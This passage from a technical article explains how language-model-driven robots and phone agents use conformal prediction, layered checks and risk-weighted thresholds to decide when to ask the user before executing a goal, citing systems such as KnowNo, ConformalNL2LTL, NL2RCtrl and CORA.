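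The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which uses calibration cases to build sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. If the model gives the white box a probability of 0.60 and the blue box 0.35, a threshold of 0.30 keeps both options and the robot asks, while a threshold of 0.40 keeps only the white box and the robot uses it without asking. A higher target success rate lowers the threshold, so more options remain and the robot asks more often.

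KnowNo often asked for help. When a robot arm sorted food according to a person's preferences, it completed 74% of tasks against a target of 75%, but asked at least once in 92% of trials. Without help, the success rate was 38%. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot asked in 67% of scenarios. A current system with ordinary requests would probably ask less often, because the researchers made many of the instructions ambiguous on purpose and the models date from 2023.

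Labelling 400 scenarios for calibration took only about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones. To guard against an unlucky calibration set, Ren and colleagues also tightened the threshold so that the target holds for 99% of possible sets.

*ConformalNL2LTL* applies the same idea to linear temporal logic and is designed to ask the user fewer questions. For each piece of the formula, the system queries GPT-4o ten times and keeps the answers that are frequent enough. If it keeps more than one, a second model, DeepSeek v3, produces its own set, and only the answers in both sets remain. The system asks the user only if more than one answer is still left. The calibration uses whichever model gave the right answer less often, so that both sets are likely to contain it.

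| Target success rate | Success with the second model | Requests that needed the user | Success without the second model | Requests that needed the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.3% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

So the second model answered most of the questions that would otherwise have gone to the user, with about the same success rate. But each figure comes from ten rounds of 20 test requests, so differences of a point or two mean little.

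The results were worse when the requests came from new kinds of task, such as relaying messages or greeting people. Success fell to between 79.5% and 84.5%. The system was wrong much more often, but it asked the user a question for only 3.5% to 6% of requests, hardly more than on familiar tasks. Most failures occurred because the right answer was missing from at least one model's set. Similarly, a system may not ask when all its candidates name the same wrong object.

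Both methods guarantee a success rate, which is harder to achieve than a low executed-error rate because a refusal counts as a failure. The guarantee holds only if the user picks the right option whenever it appears. Ren and colleagues list this as a limitation, and *ConformalNL2LTL* calls it the assumption of a "benign user".

### Satisfying several candidates at once

The system can sometimes avoid asking the user by satisfying more than one candidate, as with the intended goal and error A. Bayat and Jungers (2026) propose this for linear temporal logic in *NL2RCtrl*. Their method ranks groups of equivalent translations by size and requires the robot's controller to satisfy the top *k* groups together, abstaining if no controller can. A larger *k* is safer but makes such a controller less likely to exist, so they use conformal risk control to choose the smallest *k* that meets the budget.

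This method counts a combined goal as correct if every outcome that satisfies it also satisfies the intended goal. A goal with an unwanted addition can therefore count as correct, although it is misformulated by the definition used here.

### When two checks miss the same goals

Suppose that two checks each miss 40% of wrong goals, and the system executes a goal only if both let it through. With 50 wrong goals in 1,000 requests, the result depends on how the misses overlap:

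| Overlap | Combined miss rate | Wrong goals executed |
|---|---|---|
| No goal gets past both checks | 0% | 0 |
| The checks miss goals independently | 16% | 8 |
| They miss the same goals | 40% | 20 |

If the second check catches only errors that the first already catches, it can still add false alarms. If each check stops 10% of correct goals, the two together stop between 10% and 20% of them.

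Multiplying two published miss rates is safe only if there is evidence that the checks fail independently. They usually don't, because an ambiguous request is hard for every check. It is better to test the second check only on the wrong goals that the first one lets through.

The signal temporal logic data allow a rough version of this test. Where all translations agreed, and sampling therefore gave no warning, back-translation had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.634 on all formulas. It still helps in these cases, but it is weaker on the errors that sampling misses. Three scores that all rely on a judge model overlap even more. Averaging them gives an AUC of 0.656, compared with 0.635 for the best one alone.

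It makes sense to combine checks that test planning goals for different things. Comparing the paraphrase with the request clause by clause can catch error A, and a rule that flags "the box" when there are two boxes can catch error B. Adding a round trip to repeated sampling would help less, because both would usually miss error B if the model makes it consistently.

### Which check goes first

The cheapest checks should run first, and the ones that need the user should run last:

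| Check | Cost | What the system does if it objects |
|---|---|---|
| Parser and domain check | Almost nothing | Translates again |
| Rules that compare the request with the goal | Almost nothing | Adds a rival goal |
| Planner | Seconds, sometimes minutes | Reports that it found no plan |
| Back-translation and comparison | Two model calls | Raises the suspicion score |
| Repeated translation | Four or more model calls, plus searches to compare the goals | Raises the score and keeps the rival goals |
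| A stronger model | A few more expensive calls | Drops rivals that the model rejects |
| A distinguishing question | A few seconds of the user's time | Drops rivals that the user rejects |
| The paraphrase beside the request, or the simulated outcome | More of the user's time | Stops, or lets the user correct the goal |

This order saves the user's attention, since the user sees only requests that the automatic checks couldn't settle. It saves little computing time, because if 95% of goals are correct, nearly all of them have to pass every automatic check before the robot can start.

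*ConformalNL2LTL* uses a stronger model to settle choices that would otherwise go to the user. That is reasonable if the first model misread the request, but neither model can know which box the user means if the request doesn't specify one. When the candidate translations differ in a detail that the request leaves open, the system should ask the user without consulting the stronger model.

The system's response should also depend on the type of warning. If there are two rival goals, the system should ask the user a question that distinguishes them. If there is only one goal but its back-translation score is poor, the user has no alternatives to choose between, so the system should show the paraphrase beside the request. If the domain cannot express part of the request, no answer from the user will help, and the system should refuse that part.

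### Stricter thresholds for actions that can't be undone

A wrong goal may mean two minutes of putting books back, or it may destroy something permanently. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference in severity into the threshold rule for agents that operate mobile phones. A model scores how risky each proposed tap or swipe is, and the calibration counts harmful actions instead of mistranslations. The user chooses how much harm to tolerate. When the system blocks an action, a second model recommends asking the user, having the agent reconsider, or giving up.

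Feng and colleagues say a 1% budget limits harm to 1% of the actions the agent takes by itself, but their formula averages over all proposed actions, including blocked ones. If the agent executed only half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of the executed actions could be harmful.

For a planning goal, a simple calculation shows how much the threshold should vary. Let *w* be the probability that a goal with a given score is wrong, *c* the cost of executing a wrong goal, *d* the share of wrong goals that the user catches when asked, and *a* the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile if

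*w* × *d* × *c* > *a*

Suppose a prompt takes 10 seconds and the user catches 62% of wrong goals, like the readers of back-translations in the study of medical sentences. If putting books in the wrong box wastes two minutes, the robot should ask when *w* is above about 13%. If the robot is feeding papers into a shredder and replacing them would take ten hours, it should ask when *w* is above about 0.04%. In practice, the robot should always ask before shredding, because certifying a rate that low would take more than 2,000 calibration cases with no accepted errors.

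A single error limit for all requests isn't enough either. If 50 of 1,000 requests involve the shredder, a 1% limit allows ten wrong goals, and all ten could be among those 50. Calibrating each type of action separately prevents this, but each type then needs its own set of cases.

The planner can help check whether an action is reversible. The system takes the plan's final state as a new starting state and asks the planner for a plan back to the original state. None of these studies tried this test. Requiring an exact return is too strict for the books, because the robot has no action for stacking one book on another and so can't put the red book back on book-a. The system would have to ignore such details. The test also covers only what the domain describes, so it won't reveal that the box is going to the charity shop.

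### What happens after the system asks

The risk budget covers only the goals the system executes without asking. Suppose 5% of goals are wrong and the budget is 1%. Out of 1,000 requests, the system executes ten wrong goals by itself and sends the other 40 to the user. If the user confirms 38% of those, which was the miss rate for back-translations in the same medical study, the system executes another 15, and the executed-error rate rises to 2.5%.

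Lowering the threshold cannot bring the rate below the 1.9% calculated earlier for a user who reads every paraphrase, even if the system asks about every goal. With this user, the system can meet a budget of 1% only by refusing some requests.

One could calibrate the whole system, including the user, by recording what people confirm. For confirmation prompts, this would fit the threshold rule, because showing a wrong goal to the user can only reduce the chance that the robot executes it. Distinguishing questions fit the rule less well, because a wrong answer can replace a correct goal with a wrong one. A stricter threshold leads to more of these questions, so it might increase the number of errors. Users also read less carefully when they get more prompts, so the confirmations recorded at one threshold may not predict what users would do at another.
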